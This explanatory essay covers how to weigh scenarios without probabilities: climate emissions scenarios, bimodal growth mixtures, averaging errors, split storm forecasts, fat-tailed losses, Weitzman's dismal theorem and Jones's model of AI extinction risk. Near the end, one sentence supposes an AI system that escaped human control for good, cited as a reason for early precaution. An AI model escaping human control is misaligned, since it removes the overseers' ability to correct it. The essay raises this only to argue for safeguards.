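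In 2016 and 2017, 66 experts estimated carbon dioxide emissions in 2100, assuming that climate policy would be mild at best. Many of them had helped to build the scenarios. Their typical median was about 58 billion tonnes a year. Only three gave a median as high as the emissions in the worst-case scenario, the fossil-fuelled successor to RCP8.5, and none gave a higher one.

They agreed on little else. Nine had medians below 22 billion tonnes, about half of today's emissions, while six computer models run by other researchers gave a typical median of 87 billion. Some of the people Ho and colleagues approached refused to answer because they objected to assigning probabilities to scenarios.

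IPCC authors also form their own probabilities when none are published, as Schneider said people would. Wynes, Davis and colleagues (2024) surveyed 211 of them in *Perceptions of carbon dioxide emission reductions and future warming among climate experts*. The median answer for peak warming by 2100 was 2.7°C, and 58% saw at least an even chance of reaching 3°C. Most also expected net zero emissions before 2085, which fits poorly with those answers because it goes with less than 2°C of warming in the IPCC's scenarios. Authors with unusual views tended to think their colleagues shared them.

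Banks and investors have continued to demand probabilities. Venmans and Carr (2022) weighted scenarios to produce a single distribution of future temperatures for financial stress tests. *Climate scenarios with probabilities via maximum entropy and indirect elicitation* (Rebonato, Melin and Zhang, 2026) offers two methods. The first chooses the most evenly spread distribution consistent with what is known, which with no information gives Wigley and Raper's equal weights. The second converts economists' estimates of the damage done by a tonne of carbon dioxide into probabilities for future climate policy, after allowing for how far governments fall short of what economists recommend.

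### The scenarios of 2026

The newest set of scenarios still has no probabilities. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes seven scenarios for the next IPCC assessment and requires only that each be plausible, meaning that its likelihood is not negligible. Van Vuuren, who also worked on Ho's study, and his colleagues acknowledge recent attempts at probabilistic emissions forecasts, but say that these depend on subjective judgements that many researchers do not share.

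Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran the final versions through a simple climate model.

| Scenario | What happens | Warming in 2100, °C (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| High | Governments roll back climate policy | 3.3 (2.6–4.4) |
| High-to-Low | High emissions until mid-century, then rapid cuts | 2.8 (2.1–4.0) |
| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | 2.9 (2.2–3.9) |
| Medium-to-Low | As Medium until 2040, then gradual cuts | 2.3 (1.7–3.3) |
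| Low | Warming probably stays below 2°C | 1.8 (1.3–2.7) |
| Low-to-Negative | Late cuts, then large removals of carbon dioxide | 1.7 (1.2–2.5) |
| Very Low | Cuts as fast as is plausible | 1.6 (1.1–2.5) |

Van Vuuren and colleagues give more guidance on likelihood than the IPCC did in 2000. They call the emissions of the old top scenario implausible, which amounts to giving them a probability near zero. They also designed the High and Very Low scenarios to test the limits of what is plausible, and expect people to consider these two less likely than the scenarios between them.

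Equal weights would work badly here. The mean of the seven figures is 2.3°C, well below the 2.9°C that current policies lead to, because three of the seven scenarios explore the targets of the Paris Agreement. The midpoint of the range has also fallen, from 3.1°C in the previous set, which ran from 1.5°C to 4.7°C, to about 2.5°C in the new one. It fell partly because of cheaper solar power and new policies, and partly because a scenario that was never likely was removed.

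### Was the middle misread too?

The evidence that people misread the middle scenario is weaker than the evidence about RCP8.5. One of the five social stories behind the previous set of scenarios is called "middle of the road", and Ho and colleagues found that researchers generally understood it as the baseline, in which current trends continue. Models based on that story put emissions in 2100 at 64 to 75 billion tonnes. In the new set, Medium has 34 billion and High has 55 billion. Anyone who took the old middle scenario as a forecast therefore overestimated emissions, though by much less than people who relied on RCP8.5. The experts' 58 billion now looks too high as well. But both estimates assumed little or no new climate policy, and governments have since adopted some.

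Readers may make the same mistake with the "Medium" scenario because of its name. Van Vuuren and colleagues write that nobody should consider it the "most likely" scenario, and Hausfather warns against treating it as a forecast, since policies will probably change. He thinks they are more likely to strengthen further than to weaken. Still, the scenario's 2.9°C of warming is close to the 2.7°C that IPCC authors gave in the 2024 survey, so it works fairly well as a guess at the typical outcome.

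It is less useful as a guide to what to prepare for. Hausfather finds that even if policies stay as they are, there is about a 3% chance of reaching 4°C of warming by 2100 and a 25% chance by 2150. Designers of flood defences care most about such high outcomes because the defences have to withstand rare events. The economist Martin Weitzman thought these outcomes could outweigh everything else in a calculation of climate risk.

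### What carries over to AI

Anthropic's economists also attached no probabilities to their three AI scenarios, and the climate case suggests that readers will add their own. Some will weight the scenarios equally, as Wigley and Raper did. Others may treat one as the default, and the climate default was close to the top of the range. Scenarios without probabilities can therefore mislead people towards an extreme as well as towards the middle. The risk is probably greatest when people in another field, such as finance ministry officials, use the scenarios.

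The reassuring findings about middle outcomes are harder to transfer to AI. Emissions come from power stations, vehicles and factories that last for decades, and researchers can extrapolate from long emissions records. Global emissions combine the choices of many countries and industries, which tends to produce a distribution with one broad peak. Intermediate outcomes are also easy to imagine, because a government can carry out half of its climate plan. Neither the experts' answers nor the model runs suggest two separate peaks, so climate researchers can debate where the centre lies without first having to show that outcomes near it are likely.

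AI has no comparable record of large economic effects. There is also less time to correct a mistake, because Anthropic's scenarios extend little more than three years ahead. Nine years passed between the publication of RCP8.5 and the *Nature* commentary against calling it business as usual, and another six passed before scenario researchers dropped its successor.

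## When does an average describe a world that will not happen?

To see how unlikely a middle outcome can be, suppose AI leads to one of two worlds. Over the next 20 years, economic growth averages about 2% a year in the slow world and about 15% in the fast world. These figures are uncertain, so growth in each world follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) centred on that world's rate, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. In either world, growth then has about a two-thirds chance of being within 1.5 points of the centre and about a 95% chance of being within three.

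Someone who doesn't know which world is coming has to combine the two curves into a mixture. Let w be the probability of the fast world, s(x) the height of the slow world's curve at growth rate x, and f(x) the height of the fast world's curve. The height of the mixture, m(x), is

m(x) = (1 − w) × s(x) + w × f(x)

The area under this curve between two growth rates is the probability that growth ends up between them. The mean of the mixture is the weighted average of the two centres:

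mean = (1 − w) × 2 + w × 15 = 2 + 13w

If the mean is 8%, w is 6/13, or about 46%. So a forecaster who believes in these two worlds and expects 8% growth thinks the fast world is slightly less likely than the slow one.

By her estimates, growth of roughly 8% (between 7% and 9%) has a chance of about 0.025%, or 1 in 4,000. In the slow world, growth in that range would be at least 3.3 standard deviations above the centre, which has a chance of about 0.043%. In the fast world, it would be at least four standard deviations below the centre, which has a chance of about 0.003%. Weighting these chances by 54% and 46% gives the combined figure of 0.025%.

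A forecaster with the same 8% mean who expected a single world, also with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, would give that range about a 50% chance.

Reporting the standard deviation along with the average doesn't solve the problem. The variance of the mixture has two parts: 2.25 from the spread within each world, and w × (1 − w) × 13², or 42, from uncertainty about which world will occur. The total is 44.25, so the standard deviation is about 6.7 points. A reader given only the average and standard deviation, who assumed a single bell curve, would put the chance of 7% to 9% growth at 12%, nearly 500 times too high.

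### How far apart the worlds must be

Two kinds of world do not always produce a distribution with two peaks. According to *Is Human Height Bimodal?* (Schilling, Watkins and Watkins, 2002), a mixture of two bell curves with equal weights and equal standard deviations has two peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart.

The reason is that a bell curve bends like a dome within one standard deviation of its centre and like the side of a bowl further out. If the point halfway between the two centres is less than one standard deviation from each, both curves are dome-shaped there, and so is their sum, which makes the halfway point a peak. If it is more than one standard deviation from each, both curves bend upwards there, and so does their sum, which makes the halfway point the bottom of a dip.

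With unequal weights, the gap has to be wider to produce two peaks, because the smaller curve can disappear into the slope of the larger one. Schilling and colleagues put the threshold at about 2.4 standard deviations for weights of 40% and 60%, and 2.7 for 30% and 70%. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, those are gaps of about 3.7 and 4.1 points of growth, well below the example's 13-point gap between 2% and 15%.

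The distribution of human height has one peak, although many textbooks use it to illustrate two. In an American survey of people in their twenties, men averaged 69.3 inches and women 64.1, a gap of 5.2 inches. Schilling and colleagues calculate that two peaks would require a gap of about 6.1 inches. The combined curve for the two groups therefore has one broad top, close to the overall average of 66.7 inches. Similarly, somebody could believe that AI will either take off or disappoint and still find the middle a likely outcome, if each possibility covers a wide enough range.

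The next table keeps the two growth rates and the 46% weight, and changes only the standard deviation within each world.

| Standard deviation in each world | Chance of growth between 7% and 9% | Peaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 1 in 4,000 | two |
| 2 points | 1 in 260 | two |
| 3 points | 1 in 34 | two |
| 4 points | 1 in 18 | two |
| 6 points | 1 in 13 | one |

Doubling the standard deviation from 1.5 to 3 points makes an outcome in the middle more than 100 times as likely, although the curve still has two clear peaks. The figure of 1 in 4,000 therefore depends heavily on how precisely someone claims to know growth in each world, and few economists would claim to know it to within a point or two in an AI-driven boom.

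The chance of growth between 7% and 9% depends even more on the assumption that there are only two worlds. Suppose the forecaster allows a 1% chance of a third world, centred on 8% growth with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and keeps the other two in the same proportions. The chance rises to about 1 in 190. If she gives the third world 10%, it is about 1 in 20. She can't determine from the arithmetic whether such a world exists. She has a reason to include it if she thinks AI could automate half of the economy's tasks and then stall, and a reason to leave it out if she thinks partial automation would quickly lead to full automation.

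### Why the median jumps

The median doesn't reliably avoid the gap either. With a 54% weight on the slow world and 46% on the fast world, nearly all of the probability below the median comes from the slow world. The median is therefore 4.2%, the growth rate that about 93% of slow-world outcomes fall below. That rate is possible, but unusually high for the slow world.

If the weight on the fast world rises from 46% to 54%, the mean rises only from 8% to 9%, but the median jumps to 12.8%, which would be an unusually poor result for the fast world. With equal weights, the median is 8.5%, in the middle of the gap.

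Two analysts could publish medians more than eight points apart even if they disagree only about whether the fast world is slightly more or slightly less likely than the slow one. Readers would probably assume that they disagreed about how AI affects the economy. If both analysts instead put the chance of the fast world well below half, say at 10% and 35%, their medians would be only about 2.2% and 3.1%, and readers would see little of their large disagreement about the chance of a boom.

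### Averaging before compounding

People usually care about a growth rate because of what it leads to, such as the size of the economy. Averaging the rates before calculating that outcome gives the wrong answer.

At 2% a year, an economy is 1.5 times its present size after 20 years. At 15% it is 16.4 times its present size. With weights of 54% and 46%, the expected size is

0.54 × 1.5 + 0.46 × 16.4 ≈ 8.4

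At a steady 8%, the economy would be only 4.7 times its present size. The person who averages the growth rates and then compounds them underestimates the expected economy by nearly half. (This leaves out the spread within each world, which would raise 8.4 to about 8.6.)

The cause is Jensen's inequality, which the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen proved in 1906. A function is convex if its graph curves upwards, so that a straight line between two points on it lies above the graph. For any convex function g and uncertain quantity X,

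average of g(X) ≥ g(average of X)

The inequality reverses for a concave function, whose graph curves downwards. The two sides are certain to be equal only for a straight line. The size of the economy after 20 years is a convex function of the growth rate, because each extra point of growth adds more than the one before.

*The Flaw of Averages* (2002), Savage's article for managers, popularised the business version of this inequality. In it, a statistician drowns while crossing a river that is three feet deep on average. A more practical example is a company that stocks 5,000 units a month of a perishable antibiotic because that is the average demand. In a slow month some of the drug spoils, and in a busy month the company runs short. Neither happens in an average month, so a budget based on one leaves out the costs of spoilage and shortages.

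The size of the error in the growth example depends on how far ahead one looks. The steady growth rate that matches the expected size of the economy is 9.7% over 10 years, 11.2% over 20 and 13.2% over 50. It approaches 15% because the fast world eventually accounts for almost all of the expected total, and it already accounts for about 90% after 20 years.

Averaging can also give a result closer to the slow world. The two worlds' doubling times, 35 and five years, have a weighted average of about 21 years, which corresponds to steady growth of 3.3%. With the same two worlds and probabilities, the "average" growth rate is therefore 3.3%, 8% or 11.2%, depending on whether one averages doubling times, growth rates or the size of the economy in 20 years.

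Economists met this problem when valuing benefits in the distant future. Suppose the interest rate over the next century is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. A payment of $1,000 in 100 years is worth $370 today at 1% and about $1 at 7%, so its expected value today is about $185. At the average rate of 4%, it would be worth only $20. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, showed that the lowest possible rate is, in a well-defined sense, the right one for the very long run. But if a planner instead averages the future value of $1,000 invested today, the highest rate dominates. The planner therefore has to decide which quantity matters before choosing a middle rate.

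### When the mean is still the right answer

None of this makes the mean a mistake in itself. For any guess c, the average squared error is

variance + (mean − c)²

Expected squared error is the variance plus the squared distance between the guess and the mean. The variance doesn't depend on the guess, so the best guess is the mean, however many peaks the distribution has. Squared error penalises large misses heavily, and a guess of 8% avoids a very large miss in either world.

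The best guess changes if errors are counted differently. The average absolute error, which counts a miss of ten points as ten times as bad as a miss of one, is smallest at the median. If only hits count, the best guess is close to the highest peak. The table compares four guesses for the mixture with a 46% weight on the fast world. The second column gives the square root of the average squared error, to express it in percentage points.

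| Guess | Typical error, from squared errors | Average absolute error | Chance of being within one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (highest peak) | 9.0 | 6.6 | 27% |
| 4.2% (median) | 7.7 | 6.2 | 11% |
| 8% (mean) | 6.7 | 6.5 | 0.02% |
| 15% (second peak) | 9.7 | 7.6 | 23% |

The mean's absolute error is almost as low as the median's and slightly lower than the highest peak's. The mean does very badly only in the last column. It can therefore be true both that 8% is the safest single number and that growth will almost certainly not be 8%.

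A forecaster can't give the best answer without knowing how it will be scored. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, demonstrated this with 100,000 simulated daily forecasts of a volatile asset's value. One forecaster, the statistician, knew the process that generated the values and always predicted the true mean. The optimist always predicted 5, and the pessimist always predicted 0.05. The statistician had the lowest average squared error of the three, at 5.07, against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist beat the statistician on absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97, and the optimist beat her when Gneiting measured each error relative to the forecast. A fourth forecaster, who knew the scoring rule and adjusted his answers to it, matched or beat all three under every rule.

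Surveys often ask for a "best" prediction without defining "best". Gneiting stresses that some people may then report their mean and others their median or mode. These are usually close together when the distribution has a single broad peak, but in the growth example the mean is 8%, the median is 4.2% and the mode is 2%.

Another drawback of the mode is that it can be hard to reward forecasters for reporting it honestly. For whole-number outcomes, such as how many AI laws a parliament passes in a year, a rule that penalizes every wrong answer equally works. *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (2021) describes this as essentially the only rule that does. For continuous quantities such as growth, any exact figure has zero probability, and *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* (2018) proves that no rule can reward an honest report of the mode,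 even indirectly. The last column of the table avoids the problem by counting anything within one point as a hit, but that width is arbitrary.

The mean is enough for a decision when the payoff is linear in the outcome, meaning each extra point of growth is worth as much as the last. A government that collects 20% of a $30 trillion economy in tax will collect $6.12 trillion next year if the economy grows by 2% and $6.9 trillion if it grows by 15%. If mean growth across the two scenarios is 8%, expected revenue is $6.48 trillion, the same as certain growth of 8% would bring in. A finance minister who cared only about expected revenue next year could use the 8% figure and ignore the two peaks.

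She could not ignore them if a shortfall hurt more than an equal surplus helped, for example because she would have to cut services or borrow at a high rate. Her payoff would then have a kink, and the best plan would depend on the whole distribution.

With some curved payoffs, the middle scenario can still approximate the value of the gamble. Suppose she assumes, as economists often do, that doubling people's income is equally valuable whether they start out poor or rich. Then the gamble between an economy 1.5 times its present size and one 16.4 times its present size is worth the same as a guaranteed 4.5-fold increase. Steady growth of 8% gives a 4.7-fold increase, so it approximates the value of the gamble well, even though it describes neither world well.

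### When storm forecasts split

Weather forecasters face the same problem every day and learn within days whether they were right. They run a computer model many times from slightly different starting conditions, because small errors in measuring today's weather grow quickly. The set of runs is called an ensemble, and each run is called a member.

The World Meteorological Organization's *Guidelines on Ensemble Prediction Systems and Forecasting* (2012) explain that the mean of an ensemble of forecasts normally scores better than a single run from the best estimate of today's weather, because averaging smooths out unpredictable details. But they also warn forecasters not to rely on the mean alone, since it rarely captures the risk of extreme events.

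Forecasts of Tropical Storm Debby show how the mean can fail. On 24 June 2012, Debby was in the central Gulf of Mexico, near a point where the surrounding winds pulled in opposite directions, so a small push to one side would carry it into winds that took it further that way. *NCEP Global Ensemble System Forecasts for Tropical Storm Debby, 2012* (Colby, 2014) reports that most members of the European ensemble predicted a track to the west, while most members of the American ensemble predicted one to the east. In the European run that started a day later, the mean track followed a path that no member predicted.

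Choosing one of the groups was risky too. Torn, Elless and colleagues (2018) report in *Tropical Cyclone Track Sensitivity in Deformation Steering Flow* that the US National Hurricane Center chose the western track on 24 June, but Debby turned east and came ashore in Florida. The official 48-hour forecast was off by 512 kilometres, more than five times the center's usual error.

Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit either of two towns 1,000 kilometres apart on a straight coast. A forecast for the midpoint will always be wrong by 500 kilometres. A forecast for one town will be either exactly right or wrong by 1,000 kilometres, so its average error is also 500 kilometres. The midpoint has a lower average squared error, but anyone who used it to decide where to evacuate would always evacuate the wrong stretch of coast.

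Torn and colleagues note that some members of the European ensemble on 24 June had Debby moving slowly north, between the other two groups. Forecasters could also learn which way the storm was likely to go. Colby found that in the American ensemble stronger storms tended to turn east and weaker ones west, probably because a stronger storm is taller and is pushed more by the eastward winds high in the atmosphere. Forecast errors fell sharply once it became clear which side of the dividing line Debby was on.

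Temperature forecasts, like storm forecasts, can split between two outcomes. In *Bimodality in ensemble forecasts of 2 m temperature*, Bertossa, Hitchcock and colleagues (2021) looked for two peaks in 50-member forecasts of air temperature near the ground. In some regions, more than 30% of forecasts had two peaks, most often two to three weeks ahead. The ensemble mean lay near the low point between the peaks, and a peak could be up to four times as likely as that low point. In one forecast for the Southern Ocean, the warmer peak was close to the freezing point of water. Bertossa and colleagues suggest that this peak may have represented open sea and the colder one sea ice, which would shield the air from the warmer water.

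A small sample can seem to have two peaks when the underlying distribution has only one. When Bertossa and colleagues drew 50 values at random from a single-peaked distribution, a smoothed curve through the values showed two or more peaks about 20% of the time. They cut this to about 5% by requiring at least five values in each group and a noticeable dip between the groups. A panel of 50 AI forecasters could likewise seem to split into two camps by chance.

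An average can also mislead when every scenario includes the same event but at a different place or time. All the forecasts in an ensemble might show a violent storm, but in different places. The mean would then show a shallow area of low pressure with weak winds, as explained in *Basic ensemble Products*, a guide from the European weather centre, ECMWF. Differences in timing can have the same effect in economic scenarios. Suppose three scenarios each have unemployment of 4% except for one crisis year at 12%, which is 2029 in the first, 2031 in the second and 2033 in the third. The average path never rises above 6.7%, even though unemployment reaches 12% in every scenario.

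ECMWF therefore tells forecasters to look at the individual members, or at probabilities, alongside the mean. It also groups similar members into clusters and marks one representative of each. Forecasters can then study a few complete weather maps that the model actually produced, and use the number of members in each cluster as a rough guide to its probability.

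## What changes when the extreme outcome is rare but very large?

In the example with two growth rates, the mean of 8% was misleading because growth would almost never be close to it. With a fat tail, the middle scenario is likely, but it greatly understates the expected loss. Nearly all outcomes are mild, so a planner who prepares for a mild one will usually be right, but most of the expected loss comes from a few enormous outcomes.

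The standard example is the Pareto distribution. If the smallest possible loss is 1, the chance of a loss greater than x is

P(X > x) = x^(−a)

where a is the tail index. A lower index means a fatter tail. With an index of 1.1, half of all losses are below 1.9 and 70% are below 3. The mean is a/(a − 1), or 11, and only about 7% of losses exceed it.

Suppose someone builds a scenario set from the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of this distribution. The low, middle and high cases have losses of 1.1, 1.9 and 8.1, so even the high case is below the mean. Weighting them 30-40-30, as Swanson's rule does, gives an average of 3.5. The set misses most of the expected loss because about two thirds of that loss comes from the worst 1% of outcomes, and more than a quarter from the worst one in a million.

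The mean is infinite when the index is 1 or less. If we sort the losses into bands of 1 to 10, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000 and so on, then at an index of exactly 1, each band is a tenth as likely as the one before, but its losses are ten times as large. Every band therefore adds about 2.3 to the mean, and since there are infinitely many bands, the total grows without limit. At an index of 1.1, each band adds about 21% less than the one before, and the mean is 11.

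Each loss is finite, so a record of past losses always has an average, but that average is a poor guide to the expected loss. With an index of 1, a typical record of 1,000 losses averages about 9, a typical record of a million averages about 16, and the average keeps growing as the record gets longer. With an index of 1.1, the true mean is 11, but a typical record of 1,000 losses averages only about 6 because it contains too few of the huge losses that raise the mean. A long run of small AI accidents would therefore be weak evidence that the expected loss is small.

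In *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) suggests modelling some AI failures as rare but potentially very large. For example, a warehouse robot might usually perform like older machines but have a small chance of a failure drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution. Perrier describes two measures of this risk. Value at risk is the loss that, say, 95% of outcomes stay below, and expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 5%. For the Pareto example these are about 15 and 168, so a manager who saw only the value at risk would badly underestimate the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes.

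### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Martin Weitzman argued that fat tails are hard to avoid when a possible catastrophe has no precedent. He proved what he called the dismal theorem in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). A simplified version has four steps:

1. Future consumption, after subtracting the damage from climate change, is uncertain. Its logarithm follows a bell curve, but nobody knows how wide the curve is.
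2. People have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations, which can make a very wide curve unlikely but can't rule it out. Averaging over all the possible widths turns the bell curve into a Student's t distribution, which looks much the same in the middle but has fat tails.
3. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have less. Economists describe how quickly its worth rises with a number called risk aversion. If that number is 2, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much when consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, and 10,000 times as much when it falls to a hundredth.
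4. As consumption approaches zero, the worth of an extra unit rises faster than the probability falls. The expected worth of an extra unit in the future is therefore infinite, and society should be willing to give up nearly everything today to secure a little more for later.

More data would narrow the middle of the distribution, but any finite amount would still leave the tails fat. Disasters are rare, so there are few past examples for estimating how often they happen.

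Weitzman did not recommend spending everything on preventing climate change. He put a floor under consumption, which he derived from how much people would pay to avoid a small risk of death. Call this value L, measured in years of consumption. He thought L might be about 100 for an individual life and much higher for civilisation. With a risk aversion of 2, his assumptions give a simple formula for the largest share of consumption worth giving up to remove a probability q of catastrophe:

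share = qL / (1 + qL)

In Weitzman's example, L is 1,000 and the chance of a life-ending catastrophe is 0.5%, so the share is 83%. If L is 100 and the chance stays the same, the share is 33%. If L is 1,000 but the chance is one in a billion, the share is one millionth.

If extinction is a finite loss, however bad, the expected loss is also finite, and a small enough probability of extinction adds almost nothing to it. The answer still depends heavily on L, the size assigned to the loss. Someone who counts only people alive today will choose a much lower L than someone who also counts everyone who might live in the future.

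### What the critics said

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objected to the assumption that the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. The assumption implies that society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that could wipe out humanity, even if the chance of a collision were one in ten billion or far smaller. But real societies accept tiny risks of disaster when prevention is ruinously expensive.

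Nordhaus also showed that a fat tail alone does not produce the infinity. If falls in consumption follow a Pareto distribution, the infinity arises only when risk aversion exceeds the tail index by more than 1. He estimated the index from ten-year falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. It was about 4.2 for all the falls he counted as disasters and about 2.4 for falls of more than 70%, so risk aversion would have to exceed 5.2 or 3.4 respectively. He concluded that the tail was not fat enough to produce the infinity.

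This evidence is weaker than it looks. *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck 2010) puts the usual estimates of risk aversion between 1.5 and 4, which includes 3.4. Also, every country in Nordhaus's data could trade with others that were doing better, which would not be possible in a global catastrophe.

His point about policy is harder to answer. The theorem describes how bad the future might be, but it doesn't include policies. If nobody could stop the very worst asteroids, the damage they would do should not affect how much we spend on deflection. A planner needs to know how much an action reduces the risk as well as how large the risk is.

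Pindyck tested what happens when the harm has a limit. In his example, warming of T degrees leaves people with 1/(1 + T) of their consumption. He compared a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed distribution of warming. Both give about a 10% chance of exceeding 4.5°C, but the chance of exceeding 10°C is 0.7% with the thin tail and 4.1% with the fat tail. He then assumed that the value of an extra unit of consumption stops rising once consumption falls below some level. The table applies his formulas with a risk aversion of 2, on a scale where an extra unit is worth 1 if there is no warming.

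| Consumption left when the limit applies | Expected worth of an extra unit, thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 9% | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 5% | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| 1% | 13.0 | 63 |
| 0.1% | 13.0 | 298 |
| No limit | 13.0 | infinite |

With any limit, the fat-tailed figure is finite. With a limit at 17%, the thin-tailed distribution even gives the stronger case for action, because it puts more probability on moderately bad warming of 2°C to 4.5°C. Pindyck concludes that a significant chance of a very large loss is enough to justify insurance against catastrophe, even without a fat tail.

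### Weitzman's reply

In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011), Weitzman called infinity a "side show". He was concerned that the answer depends on details nobody can check, and the table supports this concern. The limits at 1% and 0.1% correspond to L values of 100 and 1,000 in his model. Moving from the 1% limit to the 0.1% limit barely changes the thin-tailed result but nearly quintuples the fat-tailed one.

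Weitzman also criticised how economists modelled extreme damage. In Nordhaus's well-known climate model, warming of 10°C reduced output by only 19%. If the economy grew by 2% a year for two centuries, that loss would leave people 44 times richer than today instead of 55 times. With damage that mild, even a fat-tailed distribution of temperatures makes little difference. Weitzman acknowledged that Nordhaus had never intended the damage formula for such high temperatures.

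Finally, Weitzman asked what a policymaker should do if a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed model seem equally credible. He thought she should lean towards the fat-tailed one, just as a homeowner with conflicting advice about fire insurance shouldn't toss a coin. That is reasonable when the models are equally likely to be right. But if losses have no limit, the fat-tailed model would determine her choice even if she gave it a one-in-a-million chance of being right, which is the same as Nordhaus's asteroid problem.

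As the critics argued, the theorem gives no reason to spend everything, but Weitzman was right that a limit on losses doesn't make the calculation reliable.

### How much extinction risk is faster growth worth?

*The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, assumes that the AI most able to make people rich is also the most likely to kill them. Extinction is a finite loss in his model because death has a value of zero and life has a finite positive value. He valued a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times annual consumption per person.

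In his simpler model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction. Society should keep using it until a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, when the expected loss from extinction equals the gain from extra growth. How soon that happens depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer.

With logarithmic utility, doubling someone's income always adds the same amount to their wellbeing. If the annual risk of extinction is 1%, society would then use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a risk aversion of 2, it would stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, having accepted a 4% chance. If the annual risk is 2%, the threshold for the value of a year of life falls from ten to five. A year of life is already worth more than five,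 so society should not start using the AI, even with logarithmic utility. Jones says the two annual risk figures are "completely made up".

His second model has a one-time risk of extinction when people adopt the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting.

| Utility | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption at once | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
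|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly logarithmic | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| Risk aversion of 2 | 5% | 29% | 7% | 30% |
| Risk aversion of 3 | 2% | 27% | 3% | 27% |

Infinite wealth justifies only a 7% risk in the middle row because wellbeing has a ceiling. If today's consumption is 1, Jones's formula for a risk aversion of 2 is

wellbeing = 7 − 1/consumption

Suppose wellbeing is 6 today, 6.5 if consumption doubles, and 7 if consumption becomes infinite. Moving immediately from 6 to 7 would justify a one-in-seven chance of death if people would otherwise stay at 6. But ordinary growth would deliver half of that gain anyway, after discounting later years, so the acceptable risk falls to about 7%. Under logarithmic utility, wellbeing has no upper limit, so a large enough increase in consumption can justify almost any risk of death.

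Both formulas match how much Americans value their lives today. They imply different things about how much better life would be for people many times richer than anyone in the data, and no evidence about present behaviour can settle which is right. But the usual estimates of risk aversion, from 1.5 to 4, favour the more cautious rows. Jones also points out that poor people gain more from extra consumption, so they may reasonably accept a gamble that rich people would refuse.

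Halving the death rate sharply raises the acceptable risk because the benefit of longer lives isn't capped in the same way. A person who cares only about her own chance of dying can weigh a lower risk from cancer directly against a higher risk from AI. But in the model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Jones notes that many people would consider the 10% chance of extinction worse, which would lower the acceptable risks.

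Jones's model also shows how an average can hide a catastrophe. In the gamble with logarithmic utility, the population's expected consumption is about 37 times today's level, even though there is a one-in-three chance that everybody dies.

The model appeared in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). It leaves out spending on safety, which could reduce the risk before people take it. Jones's slides for *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025) list his later paper on how much society should spend to reduce the risk.

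### When to plan for the extreme

Nordhaus suggests a way to test whether a decision depends on the tail. Engineers writing a building code might first plan for earthquakes with at least a 1% chance each year, then for those with a 0.1% chance, then 0.01%. If the safe distance from the fault soon stops changing, they can use that distance. If it keeps growing, from 100 metres to 200, 400 and 1,000, the result depends on how far into the tail they look.

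A planner can test an AI precaution similarly by changing the probability. Suppose L is 100 and the precaution costs 0.1% of consumption. By Weitzman's formula, it is worth buying if it removes at least a 1-in-100,000 chance of catastrophe. Someone who thinks it removes a 1% chance could be overestimating by a factor of 1,000, and it would still be worth buying. But if the estimate is one in a billion, L would have to be a million to justify the spending, and a critic could reverse the conclusion by choosing a smaller L.

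An ordinary estimate of expected loss can also depend heavily on invented probabilities. Suppose an AI system normally causes a loss of 1 but has a 0.1% chance of causing a loss of 10,000. The expected loss is about 11. If the analyst raises her guess to 0.2%, the expected loss rises to about 21, although the typical loss is still 1. Perrier proposes that experts choose such probabilities until there is enough data on AI failures, so their judgement could determine most of the result.

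The probabilities of some catastrophes are easier to estimate than others. Astronomers can track asteroids and count past impacts, and on Weitzman's rough figures a huge impact in the next two centuries is thousands of times less likely than a climate catastrophe. He also listed "runaway computer systems" among possible disasters, but did not estimate their probability. There is no record of past AI catastrophes to count, so estimates rest on arguments and surveys of experts, many of whom give probabilities of several per cent. If those figures are even roughly right, the case for precautions doesn't depend on multiplying a negligible probability by an enormous loss.

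The case for acting early is stronger when people can't correct a mistake later. Weitzman cites a calculation that if carbon dioxide reached 800 parts per million and all emissions then stopped, the concentration would still be about 650 a century later. Waiting to see how bad the warming gets is therefore risky. A company can switch off a faulty warehouse robot and learn from the accident, but people would have no such chance with an AI system that had escaped human control for good.

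Even well-supported precautions have to share a limited budget. Pindyck imagines twelve possible catastrophes, each of which would justify spending 10% of GDP if it were the only one. Spending that much on all twelve would take 120% of GDP. A government therefore has to compare how much risk each precaution removes for its cost, and will spend less on any one threat than it would if that were the only one.

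## Are AI outcomes likely to fall into two clusters?

The earlier examples assumed worlds of 2% and 15% growth. Whether real AI outcomes fall into two clusters depends partly on what one measures. People who expect two clusters may be thinking of economic growth, the date when transformative AI arrives, or the value of everything that happens afterwards. Someone can reasonably expect two clusters for one of these and a single broad spread for another.

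### How feedback could split the outcomes
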